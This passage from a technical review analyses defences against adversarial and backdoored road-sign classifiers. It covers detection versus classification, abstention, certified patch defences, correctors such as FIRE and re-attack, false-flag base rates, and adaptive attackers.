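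### A good detector implies a good classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for small alterations, detecting an adversarial example and finding its true label are almost equally hard if computing time doesn't matter. Researchers have often treated detection as easier.

The theorem concerns a classifier paired with a detector. For a given image, the pair is robust at distance *ε* if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within *ε*. A classifier that always answers is robust at a given distance only if it labels every version within that distance correctly. Tramèr shows how to turn a pair that is robust at *ε* into a classifier that always answers and is robust at *ε*/2:

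1. Give the image to the pair. If the pair returns a label, return that label.
2. If the pair rejects the image, search all images within *ε*/2 of it for one that the pair labels, and return that label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

This works when the original image, *x*, and the altered one, *x̂*, are at most *ε*/2 apart. If the pair labels *x̂*, the label is right, because *x̂* is within *ε* of *x*. If the pair rejects *x̂*, the search will still find an image that the pair labels, because *x* itself is one and is within *ε*/2 of *x̂*. The search may find a different image, *x*′, but *x*′ is also at most *ε*/2 from *x̂*, so it is at most *ε* from *x*. The pair is robust at that distance and didn't reject *x*′, so its label is right.

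As a simple example, suppose each sign is described by one number, with the ordinary stop sign at 0 and the ordinary speed-limit sign at 12. The pair answers "stop" below 2 and "speed limit" above 10, and rejects everything in between. It is robust at distance 8, because moving either sign by 8 or less never produces the wrong label. If an attacker moves the stop sign to 4, the pair rejects it, and the new classifier's search within 4 of that point, from 0 to 8, finds only images labelled "stop". If the attacker moves it to 7, the pair still correctly rejects it, but the new classifier gets it wrong because its search runs from 3 to 11 and finds only images labelled "speed limit".

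Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits "stop" as 000 and "speed limit" as 111. The receiver can detect one or two wrong digits, because it takes three to turn one codeword into the other. If 010 arrives, the receiver can correct it to 000, the nearest codeword, but this is right only if one digit was wrong. In general, a code that can detect up to two errors can correct one. In Tramèr's comparison, the ordinary image is the codeword and the altered image is the message with errors.

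The construction is far too slow to use in a car. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and if we tried just three values for each, the number of images to check would be more than 1,400 digits long. Clever search methods can skip most of these images, but with a neural network they may fail to find an acceptable image even when one exists.

The proof allows a partial method. If the alteration is no larger than *ε*/2 and the pair is robust, any label the search finds is correct, however quickly it was found. A car could search for a few milliseconds and abstain if it found nothing. This method would no longer be forced prediction, and it would still need a detector as good as its designers claim.

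### The reverse theorem and the published detectors

Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at *ε*/2, a designer can build a pair that is robust at *ε* by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within *ε*/2. Suppose this pair accepted an altered image with a wrong label. Every image within *ε*/2 of it would then have the same wrong label, including the midpoint between it and the original. But the midpoint is also within *ε*/2 of the original, where the classifier is always right, so the pair can't accept such an image. This proof assumes that a midpoint exists, which is true for the usual ways of measuring changes to images. The drawback is that the pair also rejects ordinary images close to a decision boundary.

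Tramèr used the original theorem to check 14 published detectors. Each detector's reported error rates gave the share of images it was supposed to protect at some distance, which Tramèr compared with the share protected by the best known classifier at half that distance. For 12 of the detectors, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to protect 75% of images against changes of up to 2.9. This implied a classifier that protected 75% against changes of up to 1.45, but the best known classifier protected only 30%. Another detector was reported to work on handwritten digits against changes much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. Changes that large would let an attacker replace a 3 with an 8.

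Such claims arose mainly because most of the papers tested fixed attacks, which were not adapted to the detector. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors with attacks designed for them. The check can't prove that a claim is wrong, because the implied classifier has unlimited computing time, and nobody knows whether that would make robustness easier to achieve. Tramèr argues that it probably wouldn't, since the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing power. The re-attack success rates of 91% and above also come from fixed attacks, so they call for similar caution.

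For defences with a mathematical guarantee, results can't be overstated in this way, and they fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the detector that Tramèr examined is guaranteed to protect 37% of images against changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. The classifier is guaranteed to protect 39% against changes half that size and 33% against the full 8/255. Having to answer therefore lowers the guaranteed share by about four percentage points at 8/255.

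### When abstaining on attacked images is free

Laidlaw and Feizi had already tested how much a classifier gains if it can abstain on altered images without penalty. Their simpler method starts with a network trained on adversarial examples and abstains on any image within a chosen distance of a decision boundary. Tramèr used essentially the same construction in his reverse theorem three years later. The method is slow because it has to attack every incoming image to estimate the image's distance from the boundary.

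Their other method, CARL, trains the network with "abstain" as an extra label. For altered images, one version of the training penalty is

−log(probability of the true label + probability of "abstain").

Suppose a network gives an altered stop sign a probability of 0.10 for "stop", 0.85 for "abstain" and 0.05 for "speed limit". Both "stop" and "abstain" count as correct, so the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of their combined probability, or about 0.05. If only "stop" counted, the penalty would be about 2.3, and training would push the network to find the true label. For ordinary images, only probability on the true label lowers the penalty.

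The table shows CIFAR-10 results in percent. The last column is the share of images that an attacker could alter, by up to 8/255 per pixel, so that the classifier mislabels them instead of abstaining.

| Method | Ordinary images: right | Abstained | Wrong | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Abstains within 4/255 of a boundary | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
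| Abstains within 8/255 of a boundary | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| CARL, moderate setting | 68.1 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 35.8 |
| CARL, strict setting | 52.8 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 |

Abstention reduced successful attacks from about half to about an eighth, but the classifier then gave no label for nearly half of the ordinary images. At 70% coverage, CARL's selective risk on ordinary images was 2.6%, compared with 10% for the boundary method. The boundary method was better against attacks at that coverage, although it faced an easier test. Laidlaw and Feizi tried six attacks on CARL, all designed to prevent abstention as well as cause an error. On the moderate setting, the strongest single attack succeeded on 30.1% of images and the six together on 35.8%, so a seventh attack might well raise the total.

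### Guarantees for inputs of any kind

Limits such as 8/255 exclude an attacker who replaces the whole image. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removes the limit. Its algorithm takes labelled training examples from an ordinary source and unlabelled test inputs that an adversary with full knowledge of the system may have chosen freely. It produces a classifier that may abstain, and it guarantees a low error rate on the test inputs and a low rejection rate on inputs from the ordinary source.

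The guarantee requires the true rule to belong to a class of limited flexibility, and the simplest one Goldwasser and colleagues mention is intervals on a line. Suppose each input is a number and the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval. The training examples are "yes" at 3, 4, 5 and 6, and "no" at 2 and 7. The interval might end anywhere between 6 and 7, so the examples don't settle the answer for 6.5. If a classifier must always answer, an adversary who knows the true endpoint can send it thousands of inputs from this gap that it gets wrong. A classifier that abstains wherever intervals that fit the examples give different answers makes no errors. With plenty of training examples the gaps are narrow, so it rarely abstains on an ordinary input.

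This algorithm would be hard to use in a car. It examines the test inputs before choosing a classifier, but a car encounters signs one at a time. A large image network is also so flexible that this type of guarantee may require an impractical amount of data. Still, the result shows that abstention allows a guarantee for 6.5 that no classifier that always answers could give.

Goldwasser and colleagues limit rejections only on ordinary inputs, so their result, like Laidlaw and Feizi's, assumes that rejecting an attacked input carries no penalty. Forced prediction rules out rejection, so the classifier must correctly label every attacked input that it could have rejected safely, even though the attacks are no stronger and the training data is no worse.

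### Guaranteed detection and guaranteed recovery for stickers

Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover stickers. If two copies of a sign each have one sticker, but in different places, the copies differ from each other in two places. The search in the proof could therefore find an image with a second sticker, which a detector designed for one sticker needn't handle.

Guarantees against adversarial patches use masks instead. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies Xiang and colleagues' PatchCleanser to German road signs, using 36 square masks placed so that every permitted patch fits completely inside at least one.

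For detection, the software classifies the sign once with each of the 36 masks. Suppose all 36 labels are right when the sign has no patch. If an attacker adds a patch, some mask hides it completely. The picture is then identical to the clean sign's picture under the same mask, so it still gets the true label. If the unmasked sign gets a wrong label, the two labels disagree and the software flags the sign.

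To recover the label, the software must also determine which of the conflicting labels is right, so it adds a second mask. If the first mask already hides the patch, the label stays the same wherever the second mask goes, whereas a wrong label changes once the second mask hides the patch. Recovery is guaranteed if the clean sign gets its true label under all 666 combinations of one or two masks.

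The 666 combinations include the 36 single masks, so on the same network every sign with guaranteed recovery also has guaranteed detection. The signs that pass the test with one mask but fail it with two are the ones that lose their guarantee when the classifier has to answer. The proof doesn't depend on why the network reacts to a patch, so it should also cover a backdoor trigger that fits inside a mask.

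PatchCleanser guarantees recovery of the correct label for 62.1% of ImageNet images when the patch covers 2% of the picture. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) guarantees detection for 69.3% of images with the same type of masks and the same patch size. This is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, but the networks differ, so part of the gap of about seven points may not come from having to give a label.

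Road signs are harder because a mask large enough to hide a sticker can also hide the digits of a speed limit. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common type of network, Saxena and colleagues could guarantee recovery for only 4.8% of signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. On a smaller network the figure was 1.7%, which included none of the 651 speed-limit images. Guaranteed detection would also have been limited, to at most about 41% of signs, because a single mask near the centre caused errors on up to 59%.

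Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of masks, often near the centre. Guaranteed recovery rose from 4.8% to 60.0% with ResNet-50, while accuracy on ordinary signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Accuracy against actual patches rose from 74.6% to 85.7%, but the patches were all digital and the attacker had designed them for the undefended network.

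Zhou and colleagues guaranteed detection for 74.3% of the same kinds of signs, with a different network and a slightly smaller patch. Their own method, HiCert, raises this percentage further. It also flags a sign if the network's confidence under any mask falls below a threshold, so some masked versions of the clean sign can get the wrong label, provided the network's confidence in those labels is low. The right-hand column below follows from the accuracy figures they report.

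| Detection method | Signs labelled correctly, with guaranteed detection | False flags among correctly labelled ordinary signs |
|---|---|---|
| All masks must agree | 74.3% | 24% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 80.7% | 29% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 91.7% | 45% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 96.6% | 59% |

With a threshold of 1, HiCert would flag every sign and guarantee detection for all of them, so the guarantee alone is a poor measure of a detector. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that certified detection has to use its fallback often. At a 45% flag rate on ordinary signs, a car that passed one such sign a minute would need its fallback about every two minutes.

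Recovery avoids those interruptions but takes longer. If one classification takes a millisecond and the computer runs them one after another, the 36 masks take 36 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels half a metre. All 666 combinations take two-thirds of a second, in which the car travels about 9 metres. The software needs the second masks only when the labels disagree, so most ordinary signs take less time.

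The car also can't check whether the sign ahead is one of the 60% with guaranteed recovery, because the check requires the true label and a clean image. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify patched images after a system is in use. It measures how many of the patched images that fooled the original classifier get their true label back with a proof that the label is correct. A car could act on a label that came with such a proof and use its fallback otherwise.

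The losses in Chow's rule allow a rough comparison on ordinary signs. Out of 1,000, the recovery system with ResNet-50 would mislabel 63. The detector that requires all masks to agree would wrongly flag about 232, and the network behind it would misread another 25, some of which the detector would also flag. If an error has a loss of 1, the detector has the lower total loss only if the loss for a flag is below a limit between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on how many of the 25 it catches. Attacks would raise that limit because the detector's guarantee covers more signs, but the size of the increase depends on how common attacks are.

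## Measuring a detector and a corrector together

Poisoned accuracy and re-attack success rates count only attacked images. On the road, most images are unattacked, and a detector will send some of them to the corrector by mistake. A corrector that recovers 85% of labels after an attack can still make the whole system less accurate, because it may also change correct labels.

### What a correction does to an ordinary image

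Re-attack, the corrector by Morimoto and colleagues, alters an image until its label changes. If the image is an ordinary stop sign that the classifier labeled correctly, the new label must be wrong. Morimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the method then creates a new adversarial example.

FIRE returns the first changed label it finds and keeps the original if no layer changes it, so an ordinary image that is wrongly flagged may keep its label. In the earlier two-dimensional example, however, the label changes. An ordinary speed-limit sign gives (5, 1), and the network outputs "speed limit" because the total is over 3.5. After many stickered signs, FIRE estimates the trigger as (0, 3). If the detector wrongly flags an ordinary speed-limit sign, FIRE subtracts this estimate even though the sign has no sticker. The result is (5, −2), which adds up to 3, so the network outputs "stop". A better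 estimate of the trigger would make this worse, since subtracting the exact trigger, (0, 4), lowers the total to 2.

### Overall accuracy

To calculate the accuracy of the whole system, let *q* be the share of inputs that someone has attacked, *d* the share of those attacks that the detector flags, and *s* the false-flag rate. *C* is the accuracy on ordinary inputs without a correction and *C*′ the accuracy after one. *A* and *A*′ are the same two figures for attacked inputs. Then

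accuracy = (1 − *q*)[(1 − *s*)*C* + *sC*′] + *q*[(1 − *d*)*A* + *dA*′].

Suppose that attackers have altered 0.1% of inputs, and that the detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. The classifier is right on 97% of ordinary inputs, but needless correction lowers its accuracy on them to 2%. Those 2% are inputs that the classifier had misread and the corrector happened to put right. On attacked inputs, correction raises accuracy from 3% to 85%. The table shows the results for 1,000 inputs, using these invented numbers.

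| Inputs | Number | Correct without the corrector | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not flagged | 989.01 | 959.3 | 959.3 |
| Ordinary, flagged | 9.99 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| Attacked, flagged | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Attacked, missed | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1,000 | 969.1 | 960.3 |

The corrector makes about 9.5 correct labels wrong and fixes about 0.8 wrong ones. Overall accuracy falls from 96.9% to 96.0%, even though the detector and the corrector both look good when tested separately.

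The cause is the low base rate of attacks. Only about 9% of flagged inputs are real attacks. The original label is right for 89% of flagged inputs and the corrected label for 9%, so the system would be right more often if it ignored its detector.

The corrector pays for itself when the labels it repairs outnumber those it breaks, which means

*qd*(*A*′ − *A*) > (1 − *q*)*s*(*C* − *C*′).

With the same rates as before, this requires an attack rate above about 1.2%, or one sign in 83. If the attack rate stays at 0.1%, the false-flag rate has to be below about 0.08%, or one ordinary input in 1,200.

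Strictly, each accuracy in the formula should be measured on the inputs it applies to. A detector may tend to flag blurred or faded signs, which the classifier often misreads anyway, so the corrector receives fewer correct labels that it could make wrong. Multiplying a false-flag rate from one paper by a correction rate from another can't account for this.

At a false-flag rate of 1%, a classifier that processes ten images a second would produce 360 false flags an hour. Their effect depends on how they are spread across signs. If each flag affects a single image of a different sign, a majority vote that includes the images before and after it can correct the error. If the detector flags the same sign in every image for three seconds, the 360 flags come from only 12 signs, but the car gets 30 wrong labels in a row for each sign.

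### When an attacker chooses the moment

Overall accuracy weights each input by how often it occurs, which makes sense for random events such as faded paint or bad weather. An attacker, however, chooses the junction, the sign and the day, and every car that passes meets the attacked sign until somebody removes the sticker. The attack rate at that sign is 100%, whatever it is elsewhere. With the invented numbers, the corrector raises the share of correct labels there from 3% to 81%, which matters far more to the passengers than a loss of 0.9 percentage points at other signs.

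Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In the example, the corrector breaks about 12 labels for each one it repairs, so it is worth having if a misread attack does more than 12 times as much harm as a broken ordinary label. In the earlier figures for a town, a missed stop counts as 100 units of harm and a needless stop as 10. If every broken label led to a needless stop, the corrector would add about 95 units of harm per 1,000 inputs and prevent at most 78. If neighbouring images corrected most of the broken labels before the car reacted, the corrector would prevent more harm than it added. Neighbouring images could not correct the errors caused by a sticker that works in nearly every image.

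The 81% is also an average, and an attacker can choose which sticker to use. Someone with access to the same model of car could test different stickers in private and use one that the corrector gets wrong. If the corrector's errors are independent across stickers and occur at the average rate, finding such a sticker would take about five attempts. The share of correct labels at the chosen sign could then be close to zero.

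A designer therefore needs separate accuracy figures for ordinary driving and for attacked signs. Combining them into one figure requires an attack rate, which nobody knows and the attacker can change.

### FIRE with false flags in the stream

Ahlers and colleagues tested how false flags from the detector affect FIRE. They used CIFAR-10, one network and the same seven attacks as before, and mixed ordinary images in with the flagged ones so that 10% or 20% of the flags were false. The table gives poisoned accuracy, in percent, on the tenth input.

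| Attack | No false flags | 10% of flags false | 20% of flags false |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 86.2 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| Blended | 64.0 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| Blind | 69.8 | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| BPP | 78.2 | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| FTrojan | 67.7 | 72.6 | 72.0 |
| InputAware | 72.1 | 69.8 | 64.1 |
| WaNet | 71.4 | 65.4 | 59.0 |
| Average | 72.8 | 71.6 | 68.5 |

The average fell by only 1.2 points with 10% false flags and 4.3 points with 20%, although WaNet lost more than 12 points. Blended and FTrojan improved, perhaps because FIRE had been subtracting too much for those triggers. On the first input, the average fell from 21.8% to 19.7% and 18.0%, respectively.

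Ahlers and colleagues conclude that FIRE is resilient to realistic detector noise. Whether it is realistic for only 20% of flags to be false depends on the base rate of attacks. With the detector from the invented example, 80% of flags would be real only if attackers had altered about 4% of all signs. To reach the same 80% at an attack rate of 0.1%, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary sign in 4,200.

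With so few real flags, FIRE would probably not learn the trigger, because it averages over everything the detector flags and the ordinary images dilute its estimate. If 9% of flags are real, the estimate in the two-dimensional example shrinks from (0, 3) to about (0, 0.26). Subtracting this from the stickered stop sign, (1, 5), leaves a total of 5.74, and the network still outputs "speed limit". The subtraction is also too small to change the label of an ordinary sign, so in this simple model FIRE does almost no good or harm when most flags are false. A real network might behave differently, because blurring also changes the activations of ordinary images.

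The test measures accuracy only on the triggered images. Ahlers and colleagues don't report how many ordinary images in the stream lost a correct label, which is the figure needed for *C*′ in the formula.

### Re-attack with a real detector

Morimoto and colleagues connected their corrector to an existing detector, Attack as Defense. The detector attacks each incoming image, measures how much effort it takes to change the label, and flags images that take unusually little. They tried four versions of the detector, each using a different attack, on images altered by FGSM, BIM, JSMA and CW. They used different networks from those in their other experiments.

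The table gives the results, in percent, for two versions of the detector when BIM made the corrections. One version measures effort with JSMA and the other with Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's labels. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the attack rate at which the corrector repairs as many labels as it breaks, assuming every uncorrected attack succeeds.

| Images and detector | Attacks flagged | Attacks labelled correctly | Ordinary images labelled correctly | Break-even attack rate |
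|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, JSMA | 99.9 | 97.7 | 88.1 | 10.9 |
| Digits, Boundary Attack | 95.5 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 95.3 | 89.9 | 85.7 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 77.5 | 74.3 | 96.4 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet, JSMA | 99.0 | 97.9 | 86.5 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 96.8 | 95.7 | 88.6 | 10.6 |

In every combination tested, the accuracy on ordinary images equals the share of them that the detector did not flag. This would be expected if the classifier had labelled every ordinary image correctly and the corrector then made the label wrong on each one the detector wrongly flagged, so that *C* is 100% and *C*′ is zero in the formula.

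Morimoto and colleagues conclude that their method corrects adversarial examples without degrading the detector's performance. This is true in that the corrector restored the true label for nearly every attack the detector caught. With Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10, for instance, it recovered about 96% of the labels it had a chance to recover. But the false-flag rates ranged from 3.6% to 17.3% across versions. Even in the most favourable case in the table, attackers would have to alter more than one image in 22 before the corrector improved overall accuracy. At an attack rate of 0.1%, it would make 36 correct labels wrong per 1,000 images and correct fewer than one.

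The experiment also shows that a corrector's accuracy can vary from test to test. In the first experiment, re-attack recovered at least 99% of labels for FGSM examples on CIFAR-10. Here it recovered the labels of only about four-fifths of the FGSM examples that the detector flagged.

### False flags on driving images

Sahu and colleagues measured false flags on images from a simulated car. They trained their detector, AD², on images from one route and tested it on another, using 1,780 ordinary samples and 2,670 attacked ones. Each sample combined views from three cameras at two successive moments. They compared AD² with four other detectors on the same images.

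| Detector | Ordinary samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| AD² | 0% |
| CyberDet | 2.5% |
| LAP4 | 10.2% |
| CoP | 99.3% |
| CoRP | 100% |

AD² also identified every attack. CyberDet, an earlier neural network trained on the same three attacks, identified almost every attack, but at ten samples a second it would raise 900 false flags an hour. CoP and CoRP look for images that differ from ordinary ones and received no examples of attacks. They flagged nearly everything, including every attack, so they have no practical value.

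Zero false flags in 1,780 samples doesn't prove that the false-flag rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.17%, 1,780 independent samples would have about a 5% chance of containing none, and at ten samples a second there would be about 60 false flags an hour. The samples all came from a single simulated route, so they were not fully independent and the true rate could be higher still. Dirt, glare and rain also affect real cameras, and AD² might not recognise a fourth type of attack.

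Stop signs may be unusually likely to cause false flags, according to *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's detector, TRACE, blends different backgrounds into an image and checks how much the network's confidence in each object changes. A trigger keeps confidence steady against any background, whereas confidence in an ordinary object, such as a banana, depends partly on its surroundings. But stop signs all have the same colour and shape, and networks recognise them so confidently that TRACE can mistake them for triggers. Zhang and colleagues had to add a filter that ignores suspicious objects if they closely match a reference picture of their class.

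They also tested SCALE-UP, which Ahlers and colleagues name as a detector that could supply FIRE with flagged inputs. On artificial traffic scenes, SCALE-UP scored 0.471 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while TRACE scored 0.914. SCALE-UP was designed for classifiers that give an image one label, and this test used networks that find many objects in a scene, so it may work better on cropped pictures of signs. Still, a designer can't assume that FIRE will receive only attacked images.

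Neither of these scores gives the share of ordinary images that a detector wrongly flags. The scale from 0.5 to 1 measures how well a detector ranks triggered images above ordinary ones across all thresholds, but a car has to use one threshold. Zhang and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. TRACE averages an F1 of 0.899 on traffic scenes. F1 depends on the share of test images that are attacked. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary images has an F1 of 0.90 if half the images are attacked, but about 0.02 if only 0.1% are.

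### Attackers who aim at the corrector

All these figures come from attacks designed to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows that the corrector will change every flagged label could instead make an ordinary sign look suspicious to the detector. The classifier would still read the sign correctly, but once the detector flagged it, the corrector would replace the right label with a wrong one. In the invented example, this would work every time the detector flagged the sign. If the system abstained instead, the same attack would remove the label and perhaps cause a stop, which is usually less dangerous than a confident error.

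An attacker can also look for a change that defeats both the detector and the corrector. Attack as Defense and re-attack make this easier because both rely on adversarial examples lying close to a decision boundary. FGSM, which tends to make larger changes than BIM or CW, already causes errors in both on CIFAR-10. The detector caught between 52% and 84% of FGSM examples, depending on the version, and the corrector then failed on about a fifth of those. FGSM isn't designed to evade either defence, so an attack designed to evade both could presumably cause more errors. Pairing the corrector with a detector that relies on a different property of the image would at least keep them from sharing this weakness.

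An attacker can also disturb FIRE's running averages with misleading images. Neither Ahlers and colleagues nor Morimoto and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Sahu and colleagues leave such attackers to future work and argue that they would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are difficult to achieve with background noise. This argument seems reasonable for interference with a camera's electronics, but it doesn't apply to printed stickers.

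Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE against an attacker who had full knowledge of it and controlled the network's training. The attacker added a training penalty for any difference between triggered and ordinary images that TRACE could measure. With a very small penalty, an attack that makes a non-existent object appear worked 97.5% of the time, and TRACE scored 0.942 against it. With the largest penalty they tried, the attack's success rate fell to 73.3%, but TRACE's score fell to 0.620, not far above chance. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the drop in the attack's success rate. For a car, though, an attack that works nearly three times in four and is hard to detect may be worse than one that nearly always works but is usually flagged.

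TRACE has no corrector, so this test measures only detection. Doan and colleagues came closer to testing correction when they trained networks to hide triggers from the heatmap that Februus uses. Mask-based guarantees such as PatchCleanser's hold even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence, as long as the patch fits inside a mask.

### What a sound test would report

To be useful to a car maker, a test of a detector and a corrector would need to report at least:

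- the rates of false flags and missed attacks at the threshold the car will use, and the accuracy of corrected labels on ordinary and attacked inputs separately
- accuracy on the first flagged input of a new attack, and on repeated images of the same sign
- the total delay from camera image to final label, on the car's own computer
- results against attackers who know the classifier, the detector and the corrector
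- what the vehicle does as a result, compared with the same vehicle using its fallback

Delays also need to be measured on ordinary images that the detector wrongly flags. Morimoto and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps for re-attack with FGSM. An adversarial example close to a boundary may need only a few steps, but an ordinary image further away needs more. If each step took a millisecond, 1,000 steps would take a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. The detector itself need not cause a noticeable delay, since Sahu and colleagues report a detection time of 0.16 milliseconds for AD² on a workstation graphics card.

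The accuracy of individual labels is a poor guide to the effect on driving. Sahu and colleagues ran two driving systems along a simulated route of 1,130 metres, with cameras recording 20 images a second. One of them, Transfuser, had a perfect driving score of 100 when not attacked. When they blurred one image in 11, leaving 91% untouched, its score dropped to 36. That is the score after penalties for two collisions with other vehicles. With one image in four blurred, the score was 18, and with all of them blurred it was 0.13.

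Single runs like these can also mislead. The other system, Interfuser, scored 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, yet it scored 100 in several runs under attack. Under one of the attacks that added objects, Transfuser did much worse with one image in four altered (1.1) than with all of them altered (23.4). The result seems to depend on which images the attack alters. A sound test would therefore repeat each route many times, varying the other traffic's behavior, for the undefended car, a car that uses its fallback after a flag, and a car that acts on the corrected label.
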